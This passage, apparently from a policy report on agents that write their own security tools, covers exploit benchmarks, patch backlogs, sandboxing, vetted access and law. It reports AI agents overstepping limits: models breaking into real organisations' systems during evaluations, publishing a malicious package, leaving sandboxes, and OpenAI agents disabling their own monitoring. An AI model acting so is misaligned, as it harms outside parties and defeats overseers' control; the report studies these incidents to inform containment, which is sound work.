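The scaffold seems to matter less than the model, at least for difficult exploits. Cheng and colleagues report results on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 old vulnerabilities in V8. With a standard scaffold, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of them, and no other model achieved it on any. Only one other model achieved it with a proprietary scaffold, on two vulnerabilities.

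Ready-made agent frameworks are another source of risk, because they let an attacker automate much of an intrusion even if the agent never writes a tool of its own. Google has seen an attacker use CAIRN, an open-source framework, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another attacker scanned organisations across Asia with a customised version of PentAGI, a similar framework. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offers advice on defending against intrusions that use such frameworks.

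The table summarises what can be attributed to each cause.

| Evidence | Stronger model | Self-written code | Ready-made software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview compared with older models | Explains most of the difference | Necessary for every model | The same for every model |
| Wei and colleagues' experiment | The same model, except when retrained | Not tested separately | The same starting scaffold |
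| exploit_agent | Contribution unknown | Wrote the exploits | Contribution unknown |
| Intrusions with CAIRN and PentAGI | Contribution unknown | Contribution unknown | Automated parts of the attack |

No one has yet tested whether keeping self-written tools for reuse helps an attacker. Mako's results can't answer this because its developers built and tested its tools on the same applications. Comparing an agent's performance with and without a saved tool library on a series of new patches could answer it.

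### The case for a defender advantage

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition. They point to fuzzers, which some people feared would mainly help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers find vulnerabilities, but they are now a standard part of defence, as in OSS-Fuzz. Developers could similarly use models to fix bugs before releasing code. Anthropic adds that models can write new software with far fewer security bugs.

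The comparison with fuzzers applies better to finding vulnerabilities than to exploiting them. A fuzzer finds a crash, but someone still has to turn it into an exploit, and for years the shortage of people who could do this limited the damage. Mythos Preview can both find the crash and turn it into an exploit.

Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could have the advantage at first, especially if AI companies release such models carelessly. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to 12 months, a period that began in November 2026. Defenders may have little time to use their early access.

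### Building attack agents for defence

Some researchers argue that defenders should build attack agents themselves. Guan and colleagues propose adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses in a network before an attacker arrives. Wei and colleagues' approach to risk assessment also depends on building such agents, because evaluators have to improve an attack agent to find out what an attacker could achieve with it.

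The argument is strongest when an exploit would change what the defender does. A company has to decide which of hundreds of patches to install first, and Microsoft's ratings may no longer be reliable. If an agent can take full control of a machine through a vulnerability rated "unlikely" to be exploited, the company has a good reason to patch it first. An exploit is less useful if the company would have installed the patch immediately anyway.

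Building an attack agent also creates something an attacker could steal or copy. Guan and colleagues withheld important details of their worm and plan to give the code only to researchers who pass a vetting process. This reduces the risk but also means fewer defenders can use the work.

### Discovery is faster than repair

A vulnerability report protects users only once someone fixes the software and they install the fix. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos Preview to secure important software, soon found far more vulnerabilities than maintainers could repair. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6%, according to its own count, quoted in Openwall (2026).

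Maintainers did somewhat better with serious vulnerabilities. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that they had patched 75 of 530, or 14%, after roughly a month. At that rate, the remaining 455 would take about another six months even if no new reports arrived. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

These early figures partly reflect how recent the reports were. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious vulnerability, so many reports may have been too recent for maintainers to have patched the problem. But that average includes only vulnerabilities they had already patched, and the harder ones will take longer. The backlog may be quite different by now, although radare2's only maintainer was still receiving hundreds of reports at once in the autumn.

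Many findings had not reached the maintainers. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports more than 10,000 candidates, but reviewers had confirmed only 1,726 as real and 1,094 as serious, so the headline overstates what was known at the time. VulnCheck, a security company, later noted that Anthropic had reported less than 10% of its findings, and that maintainers had patched 18 of the published ones before Anthropic told them. Careful review spares maintainers from false reports but leaves real vulnerabilities open for longer.

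The security writer Bruce Schneier was more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of them, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic does have a good reason to withhold details of unpatched vulnerabilities, since attackers could use them.

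Every published patch, however quick, gives attackers a chance to build an N-day exploit, which works against users who don't yet have the fix. A programme that produces thousands of patches therefore creates thousands of these chances. Riley reports Google's view that this may be more efficient for attackers than searching for zero-days, because a patch narrows the search. In Xiao and colleagues' Firefox sample, the median time between a fix appearing in the public source code and reaching users was 19 days. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly minor releases.

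Defenders therefore need to install patches faster, as well as find more bugs, to gain an advantage. Fast patching is feasible for a browser that updates itself, but much harder for medical devices and industrial control systems, which may have fixed maintenance windows or rely on a manufacturer for every update. Safer programming languages and stronger built-in defences would reduce the number of patches new systems need, but they would do little for equipment already in use.

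## Containing code that an agent has just written

Anyone who runs a security agent, including a defender, has to run code that nobody has read. The code may be faulty or insecure, and a hostile file may have influenced it. A safe setup therefore limits what any program on the machine can do, regardless of its contents. Tools that the agent keeps need further checks, because they will run again on tasks nobody anticipated.

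### Why approving tools by name is not enough

Many scaffolds control an agent with a list of approved tools. The agent might have permission to read files and run Python, for example, but not to delete files or use the network. This works if each tool does one narrow thing, but a few lines of Python can delete a folder, open a network connection or start another program. Removing the download command `curl` from the list achieves little if the agent can write its own downloader. Once the list includes a shell or an interpreter, the agent's real permissions are those of the user account that runs its code.

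Inspecting each script before it runs isn't enough to contain the code an agent writes. People can't keep up with an agent that writes several scripts per task, and by Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, no program can correctly predict whether every other program will behave harmfully. Practical checkers will therefore miss some harmful scripts and block some harmless ones.

The alternative is to limit effects. Suppose an agent is writing a fuzzer for the toy image parser:

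| Effect | What a careless script might do | A limit that doesn't depend on the script |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Overwrite the parser's source or read the analyst's private keys | The source is read-only, the keys are on another machine, and one folder is writable |
| Network | Send test files to somebody else's server | The machine has no outside connection |
| Credentials | Use a password from a forgotten settings file | The machine holds no lasting passwords or keys |
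| Processes | Start copies of itself until the machine stalls | The operating system caps memory and the number of processes |
| Time | Keep running after everyone has stopped watching | An outside timer shuts the machine down |
| Money | Call a paid service thousands of times | The service that pays the bills enforces a budget |

A list of tools is still useful for actions outside the machine. If a narrow tool holds each bug report until a person approves it, the agent can't bypass that approval as long as it has no other route out. Kok Tin Gan of the security company NyxLab described the general task to PBS as deciding what authorities an agent has, which of its actions need approval and how to keep it within scope.

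### Instructions are not limits

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows what can happen when a limit exists only in the prompt. Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Nothing in the prompts limited where the models could look for the flag. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, models broke into the real systems of three organisations. A later search found a seventh run, from January 2026.

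In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models said they thought the real systems were part of a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The difference matters a lot for training but much less for containment, because an agent without a network connection can't reach outside systems, whether it is confused or reckless. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

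Telling the agent its scope does help. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But the company also built a replica exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of those runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. (The replica was itself a simulation, and the newer models always said so before acting, which makes the rates hard to interpret.)

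In November 2026, Anthropic tested its models in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Suspicion of being in a test also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, so its behavior in real use is harder to predict.

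A rate of 3.1% is a big improvement, but it isn't low enough to replace a sandbox. If an agent oversteps on 3.1% of tasks, independently each time, the chance that it does so at least once is 47% over 20 tasks and 96% over 100. At Mythos 5's rate of 39%, the chance is 92% over five tasks. Ordinary tasks presumably offer fewer openings than a sandbox with deliberate weaknesses. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, for instance, it found the model working around permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, though that could still mean nearly 100 cases per million.

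By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In the best-known case, an agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as unacceptable. The lesson for designers is to block outside connections by default and to immediately alert someone whose job includes contacting the affected organisation.

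ABC News reports two other cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An agent shouldn't have write access to its own monitor's settings, even if it gives a plausible reason for changing them.

### Containers and system-call filters

On Linux, the most lightweight form of isolation is a container. The code runs as an ordinary process, but the kernel gives it a restricted view of the machine, with its own file tree, process list and network interfaces. The kernel also caps its memory, processor time and number of processes. These restrictions stop most accidents, such as a script deleting the wrong folder or filling the machine's memory.

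Containers barely slow a fuzzer down, but they can interfere with it. According to LLVM's manual, AddressSanitizer maps more than 16 terabytes of address space on 64-bit machines but uses very little of it. A limit on address space will therefore stop a program built with AddressSanitizer from starting, so the operator should limit the memory it actually uses. Many Linux systems also pass each crash to a reporting program, which causes a delay that the fuzzer AFL++ can mistake for a hang. Crash reporting is configured on the host, so the operator has to change the setting before the agent starts.

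The main weakness of a container is that it shares the host's kernel. Programs use *system calls* to have the kernel do things such as open a file or make a network connection, and a bug in the kernel code that handles any of these calls might let a program escape the container. A system-call filter reduces this risk by checking each call before the kernel acts on it. The default filter in Docker, the most widely used container software, blocks about 44 of more than 300 calls.

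System-call filters can check a call's number and simple arguments but can't follow a pointer to a file name, so they can stop a program from opening any file but can't block only certain files. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, system-call filtering isn't a sandbox by itself. Filters can also break security tools. Debuggers and AddressSanitizer's leak detector need a call that lets one process inspect another, which a strict filter may forbid. If the filter kills a process for making a forbidden call, a fuzzer may report this as a crash in the program under test.

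A stronger option is gVisor, a sandbox from Google. It puts a second, smaller kernel between the program and the host to handle most system calls. Each call takes longer, so the slowdown depends on how many calls the fuzzer makes. libFuzzer calls the parser repeatedly within one process and makes few system calls, so it should lose little speed. AFL++ in its default mode starts a new process for every input and will lose much more.

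### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that takes control of that kernel must still exploit a flaw in the software that simulates the hardware before it can reach the host. A virtual machine is probably the right default for code that nobody has read, especially if the agent handles malware.

Virtual machines can now start quickly. The specification for Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for small virtual machines, sets limits of 125 milliseconds to start a minimal machine and 5 MiB of extra memory to run it. In a three-hour fuzzing job, that delay is about a thousandth of one per cent of the running time. But starting a new machine for each file would slow a fuzzer from 10,000 files a second to eight, so files within one job have to share a machine. The operator can destroy the machine after the job, along with anything harmful that the agent or a hostile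 file has left on it.

The isolation software can have vulnerabilities too, and a security agent's job is to find vulnerabilities. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities in an Anthropic benchmark. Faults in isolation software have already let models from OpenAI and Anthropic reach beyond their test environments. The operator should therefore patch the host quickly and keep nothing valuable on it. For example, Anthropic ran its evaluations on dedicated infrastructure with no access to customer data or sensitive internal systems, which limited the damage Anthropic suffered but not the damage to outsiders.

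### Network access

Fuzzing a local program needs no network access, but building it often does, because the build downloads third-party packages. During the build, the operator can let the sandbox reach a mirror that serves fixed versions of approved packages, then close that connection before fuzzing starts. The scaffold runs outside the sandbox, where it can still call the model, and passes only commands and results across the boundary.

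The package mirror should be read-only. A rule that allows all traffic to a well-known software site also allows uploads, which can do serious harm. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a malicious package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed and ran it in about an hour.

Requiring approval for new packages is inconvenient. If the agent needs another package partway through a task, it has to wait for approval or write a substitute, which encourages it to write more code that nobody has read.

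An operator should test a network block before trusting it. Both Anthropic and the company that built the exercises thought the sandbox was closed. A short script inside the sandbox can try to reach several outside addresses that the operator controls, using every available type of connection. The job should start only if every attempt fails. The security company Sophos recommends assuming that an agent can reach the whole internet until the containment is shown to prevent it.

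### Credentials and target scope

Some jobs need a credential, such as a key for reading a private code repository. A key that expires after an hour is less useful to a thief than one that lasts a year, but an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, so the key's permissions matter more than its lifetime. It should give read-only access to one repository. Better still, a service outside the sandbox can hold the key and add it to approved requests, so that scripts never have access to it. A fuzzing job on local code usually needs no credentials after the build, so withholding them from that point is one of the easiest protections.

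If the agent has to contact a target over a network, the operator should list the permitted addresses, ports, hours and request rate in a file that software can enforce. The agent can read the file but not change it, and a gateway outside the sandbox drops any traffic the file doesn't permit. Listing addresses is safer than listing names alone. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked that website.

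Such a gateway can stop an agent from connecting to systems outside its permitted scope. Anthropic's internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets after it failed to reach the intended one, and a gateway that allowed only that target would have blocked the first wrong connection. But a gateway doesn't prevent harmful actions within the scope, so it would allow a request that deletes every record on an authorised server. It also doesn't track where the server sends data next, so a test order on a shop's website might reach a real payment company. Sophos warns that an agent authorised to attack its owner's systems may also attack the owner's suppliers.

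### Logs and monitors

A log that the agent can edit is poor evidence, particularly after the agent has misbehaved. The sandbox should send records to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Useful records include every command, the text of every script before it runs, and every attempted connection.

Recording every fuzzing input is usually impractical. At 10,000 files a second, a three-hour job produces 108 million files, or 10.8 gigabytes even at 100 bytes each. A purely random generator will produce the same files again from its code and *random seed*, the starting number from which the computer derives its random choices, so saving those two is enough. A coverage-guided fuzzer is harder to replay exactly, so the log should also include any input that the fuzzer adds to its pool or that causes a failure.

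Logs can help prevent harm only if someone reads them in time. Anthropic had transcripts of its four incidents, the earliest from January, but began its review only in late July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident. To make sure it had found them all, Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude read those and found no further incidents as serious as the four. A similar search could run every day on a much smaller scale.

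Monitors that act during the job are more useful. In tests on the transcripts, Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the classifiers that guard its Fable 5 model against cyber misuse would have blocked all three original incidents. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation. A rule that checks destinations against a list of permitted addresses avoids this weakness because it doesn't use the agent's explanation.

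Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats sandboxing, blocking classifiers and reviews of code changes as interventions that can stop an action, and separately discusses monitoring that takes place afterwards.

### Permissions for an agent that writes a fuzzer

Suppose a company wants an agent to write and run a fuzzer for an open-source parser. The middle column lists suitable permissions for this job. The right-hand column shows what has to change if the agent tests a live server that uses the parser. The numbers are illustrative.

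| | Local copy of the parser | Live server |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | New virtual machine for each job | The same, with a gateway as its only exit |
| Files | Read-only source and one 20 GB writable folder | The same, with restricted access to responses that may contain personal data |
| Network | Package mirror during the build, then nothing | Listed addresses and ports only |
| Credentials | None | A test account that expires at the end of the session |
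| Processes | 16 cores, 64 GB of memory, 500 processes | One worker, at most five requests a second |
| Time | 24 hours | A window agreed with the server's owner |
| Money | \$50 for the model, no access to cloud accounts | The same, and no requests that could charge a customer |
| New code | Runs without approval | Runs first against a local copy, then needs a person's approval |
| After a crash | Save the input and continue | Stop and call the owner |
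| Log | Scripts, random seeds and failing inputs | Every request and response as well |

The local agent has a lot of freedom. Even if it writes bad code, crashes the parser a million times and ruins its own machine, the operator loses at most a day, \$50 of model usage and the cost of computing. Asking for approval at every step would slow the agent down without preventing much harm. Sending a report to the parser's maintainers requires separate permission, because it has effects outside the machine and a false report wastes their time.

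A mistake on the live server harms the owner's customers, and destroying the agent's virtual machine doesn't undo the harm. The owner's written permission is necessary but doesn't make a test safe. Fuzzing also works badly at five requests a second, because an eight-hour window allows only 144,000 tests, which the local fuzzer could run in under 15 seconds. It makes more sense to find the fault locally, then send the server a few harmless requests to check whether it runs the affected version. If the company needs to test the whole system, it can build a copy with invented data and no connections to suppliers.

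### From throwaway script to kept tool

Destroying the virtual machine removes a script that the agent needed only once. A script kept for reuse has to leave the sandbox and enter a library, where later agents may treat it as trustworthy. Software teams already have ways to vet code before it enters a library, but researchers have tested only some of them on tools that agents write.

| Step | What it can catch | Evidence for agents' tools |
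|---|---|---|
| Static scan | Known insecure patterns in the code | Measured: automated audit and repair removed most of the vulnerabilities in one study, with language models as judges |
| Held-out tests | Wrong answers on inputs the agent hasn't seen | Measured as a way to find faults, but not as a condition of entry |
| Record of origin | Tools that came from a compromised session or source | Proposed |
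| Signature | Changes to a tool after it passed its checks | Proposed for agents, standard for ordinary software |
| Human approval | A suspicious purpose or excessive permissions | Proposed |
| Check on reuse | A sound tool on the wrong task | Partly measured: safety warnings had mixed results |
| Removal | Outdated tools | Researchers have measured how harnesses decay, but not the benefit of removing them |

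Held-out tests are probably the most valuable step, because many self-written tools pass their first task and fail on other inputs. The tests have to be kept outside the agent's sandbox, or the agent may write a tool just to pass them. If a tool fails on a fraction $f$ of inputs, the chance that it passes $n$ random tests is $(1-f)^n$. Eleven tests, the typical number in Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's benchmark, leave a 5% chance of missing a tool that fails on 24% of inputs. Getting the same assurance for a tool that fails on 1% of inputs would take about 300 tests. Even then, random tests give little assurance against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random.

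For a fuzzer, the tests should include the planted bug recommended earlier and a correct version of the parser, on which the fuzzer should report nothing. Testing the correct version can reveal crashes caused by the harness itself.

A record of origin lists the model and scaffold that produced the tool, the task, the files the agent had read and the tests the tool passed. If an analyst later learns that a malware sample contained hidden instructions, they can use the record to find the tools that came from sessions that opened that sample. A cautious operator would keep tools from such sessions out of the library unless a person had reviewed them.

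A digital signature shows only that the code hasn't changed since a checking service approved it. The service must keep the signing key away from the agent. Signatures achieve little unless signed code has extra permissions, such as running outside the virtual machine or contacting a live server. Without that difference, the agent can write a new, unsigned script instead.

It is impractical for a person to approve every script an agent writes, but feasible for them to approve a library of tools the agent keeps. Live-SWE-agent wrote about 3.3 tools per problem in a small test. At that rate, it would write roughly 1,640 tools for the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and a reviewer would need 410 hours to check them, assuming 15 minutes each. Yunjue Agent kept 97 tools after 2,500 questions, which would take about 24 hours to review. The reviewer might still approve code without reading it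 properly, and no published study seems to have measured how many faults people catch in agents' tools.

Approving a tool when it enters the library doesn't make every later use safe. In the archive-style tasks that Shao and colleagues designed, nearly half of the failures involved a secure tool that the agent used unsafely. A check on reuse can compare the new task with the tool's record, for example to confirm that the file format version is the same and that the tool needs no more access than before. It can also rerun the planted-bug test in a few seconds. The sandbox should apply the limits of the current task, not those of the task for which the agent wrote the tool.

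Saved advice needs checking as well as saved code. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise its strategies over three rounds of SWE-bench Verified, without changing the model. With the summaries in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. A scanner for insecure code would have found nothing wrong with a page of programming tips, so the operator has to test the whole agent again after its library changes.

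A new model also needs a new test, because it may use the same tools differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company held a 24-hour alignment review before its staff began to use Mythos Preview widely, to reduce the risk of damage to its internal systems. Such reviews can miss a lot, and Anthropic admits that its later pre-release testing of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the model's incident revealed.

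The simplest way to remove old tools is to give each one an expiry date. A harness might expire after six months or when the parser's next major version appears, whichever comes first, and return only if it passes its tests again. The library should keep the record of a tool's origin after deleting the tool, so that investigators can still find which earlier results depended on it. If a fuzzer later proves broken, someone should rerun its old jobs.

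## Access, law and accountability

A sandbox limits what an agent's code can reach, but it doesn't determine who may run the agent or which systems it may test. AI companies decide who may use the strongest models, and a system's owner decides whether an agent may test it. Computer-misuse law backs the owner's decision. Almost none of the rules on access and testing mention tools that an agent writes for itself.

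### Cyber thresholds

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks that define levels of dangerous capability, called thresholds, and the precautions for each level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, using tools but no human help.

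OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 after the model reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the new model wrote working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities it had reproduced. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed 166.

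OpenAI released the model despite its Critical rating. However, it is starting with a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview mainly because of the model's hacking ability, and made that decision without a set threshold. It states in the system card that its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, didn't require the restriction.

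A rating also describes a model at the time of testing. Customers may later run the model with a large library of tools it has written since, and neither company seems to have said when a growing library would call for a new rating.

### Vetted access in late 2026

OpenAI launched its vetting programme in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Anthropic followed in April with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to \$100 million in usage credits (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

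Anthropic and OpenAI now both have tiers of access. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and on the support pages for Daybreak, the current name of OpenAI's programme. A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner has authorised to find its weaknesses.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can get it | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking suspected vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, multi-factor login |
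| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration tests, development of exploits and attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Evidence of security work, background checks, limits on outgoing network traffic |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each | In-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Defensive work with general models | Organisations and individuals | Individuals need a physical security key |
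| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Vulnerability research and exploit validation with specialised models | Approved organisations | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval and a list of permitted network addresses |

Approval reduces misuse screening but doesn't remove it. OpenAI may still block, slow or reroute a risky request, and the model may refuse it. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. It also keeps customers' data by default to check for misuse.

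Red Team Access is the only tier whose description mentions developing attack tools. The terms don't distinguish between tools written by a person and tools written by Claude, so whether a tool is allowed depends on its purpose. An agent with Defense Access can presumably write a fuzzer or a small script to confirm a vulnerability, but not a full exploit kit. That boundary will be hard to enforce because such a script is often the first step towards an exploit.

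Anthropic is stricter with firms that use Claude on behalf of clients. Each service needs its own approval, and a named company officer must sign off on it. The client can't prompt the model or see its raw output, and receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. A person would therefore have to review any scanner an agent wrote before the firm passed it on.

Quartz (2026) reports that Glasswing partners have been allowed since May 2026 to share findings, tools and code from the programme with outsiders, including the public, as long as they follow responsible-disclosure standards. A fuzzer that Mythos Preview wrote for one partner could therefore reach defenders who have no access to the model.

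In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares this kind of vetting with the "know your customer" rules for banks, which have to verify who holds each account. US law also made banks liable for what criminals did with their accounts, and a bank couldn't avoid liability by choosing not to look. AI companies have adopted the identity checks, but it is unsettled whether they would bear similar liability.

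### Who is left out

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, because the two companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that large firms can afford the necessary contracts, but the open-source projects they depend on can't. Volunteer maintainers then receive the bug reports without access to the models.

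This objection was stronger in April than it is now. Open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply to Anthropic as individuals, even on the cheapest paid plan, and the company aims to answer within two days. Defense Access includes the Mythos models. OpenAI is offering defenders \$1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak*.

Small defenders are still at a disadvantage in offensive testing. An individual can't get Red Team Access at all, however competent or well-intentioned. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and evidence of recent work.

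Access also depends on where an organisation is and whom it serves. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists, among its reasons for refusal, the risk that a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but an honest hospital can do little about them if it is in a country where the risk of government compulsion is high.

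Another criticism is that vetting doesn't stop attackers. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that access controls fail once capable models are widely available. An attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without being vetted and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

One proposal is to build offensive agents despite the risks, restrict them to audited practice networks, and use the findings to train agents that only defend. Attackers with open-weight models can ignore both audits and access rules, but the proposal can help defenders prepare for them. Vetted access can do the same if defenders use the head start to fix vulnerabilities.

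### Permission to test

Approval from an AI company isn't permission to test anyone's system. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that customers own, operate or have explicit authorisation to test. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to intentionally damage one by sending it code. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorisation when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose.

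Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a system's owner from suing.

Under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is also an offence to make or adapt a program intending it to be used for unauthorised access. A person who has an agent write such a program would have trouble arguing that the agent made it. But if an agent writes an unrequested exploit inside a sandbox, its operator would normally lack that intention.

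### When a new tool leaves the agreed scope

Suppose a shop hires a security firm to test its website. The firm's agent writes a crawler that follows every link, and the crawler starts sending test inputs to a delivery company's server. The shop couldn't have authorised this because it doesn't own the server.

Criminal liability would depend largely on what people at the firm knew. If they thought the crawler would stay on the shop's site, a prosecutor would struggle to show that they intentionally entered the other server. Their defence would be much weaker if they had watched the same thing happen the week before and changed nothing. No court seems to have ruled on a case like this.

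A civil claim requires less proof than a criminal charge. The delivery company could argue that the firm was negligent to run code that nobody had read while a network connection was open. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations after a misconfiguration left such a connection open, so a firm would now struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. The shop might also sue for breach of contract if the agreement named the permitted systems.

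California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. A firm sued over its agent's actions could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that something else caused it.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive comes closer than most laws to addressing self-written tools. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. A tool that an agent writes seems to count as a new feature, so the manufacturer may be liable for it. But the directive compensates only individuals and excludes damage to property they use only for work, so it wouldn't help the delivery company.

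Training can make an agent less likely to stray outside its permitted scope. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. But training doesn't change who is responsible when the model strays. A contract can settle some questions of responsibility beforehand by naming the permitted systems, stating whether the agent may run new tools on a live server, and saying who must stop the test and notify outsiders if something goes wrong.

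### Export rules

Export rules might also apply to an agent that writes attack tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on controlling exports of arms and dual-use technology, added "intrusion software" to its list in 2013. The US and the EU have both adopted the relevant entry as 4D004.

The definition has two parts, and a program must meet both:

1. Its design lets it avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat protective measures, such as a sandbox or the randomisation of memory addresses.
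2. It extracts or changes data, or it alters the normal path of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside.

Entry 4D004 doesn't cover intrusion software itself. It covers software "specially designed" or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software. Read literally, this would apply to an agent's work roughly as follows:

| Item | Likely position under 4D004 |
|---|---|
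| A fuzzer for the toy image parser | Outside, because it produces files that cause failures, not intrusion software |
| A general model that can write exploits | Probably outside, because its developers designed it for many purposes |
| An agent built to produce exploits that defeat protective measures | Possibly inside |
| One exploit written by that agent | Outside, because the entry doesn't list intrusion software itself |
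| An exploit generator that the agent writes and saves | Possibly inside |

Even an item inside the entry may not need a licence. The US has a broad exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, whose main exclusions are embargoed countries and certain government customers. US rules also generally exempt published software, which would include most open-source agents. Security researchers objected to an early US draft because it threatened ordinary work on vulnerabilities, and in 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted technical information exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks.

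Runtime tool creation complicates these rules. A customer who uses a model over the internet doesn't receive the model, and US officials have generally not treated remote use of software as an export of it. But if the agent writes an exploit generator on an American server and a customer in another country downloads it, controlled software may have crossed a border without anyone at the AI company knowing it existed. No agency seems to have said whether the company or the customer would be the exporter.

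Governments can also restrict access to models without relying on the list. On 12 June 2026, a White House directive banned all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused both models for everyone in response. Defenders who had built their work around those models lost access overnight, which is a risk of depending on a few suppliers.

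### Reporting what agents find

A person who finds a vulnerability in someone else's software usually reports it privately, gives the maintainer time to repair it, and then publishes. Anthropic follows this practice for vulnerabilities that Claude finds, and its *About this dashboard* explains that outside security firms check the findings and notify the maintainers. OpenAI's similar *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) explicitly covers flaws that agents find.

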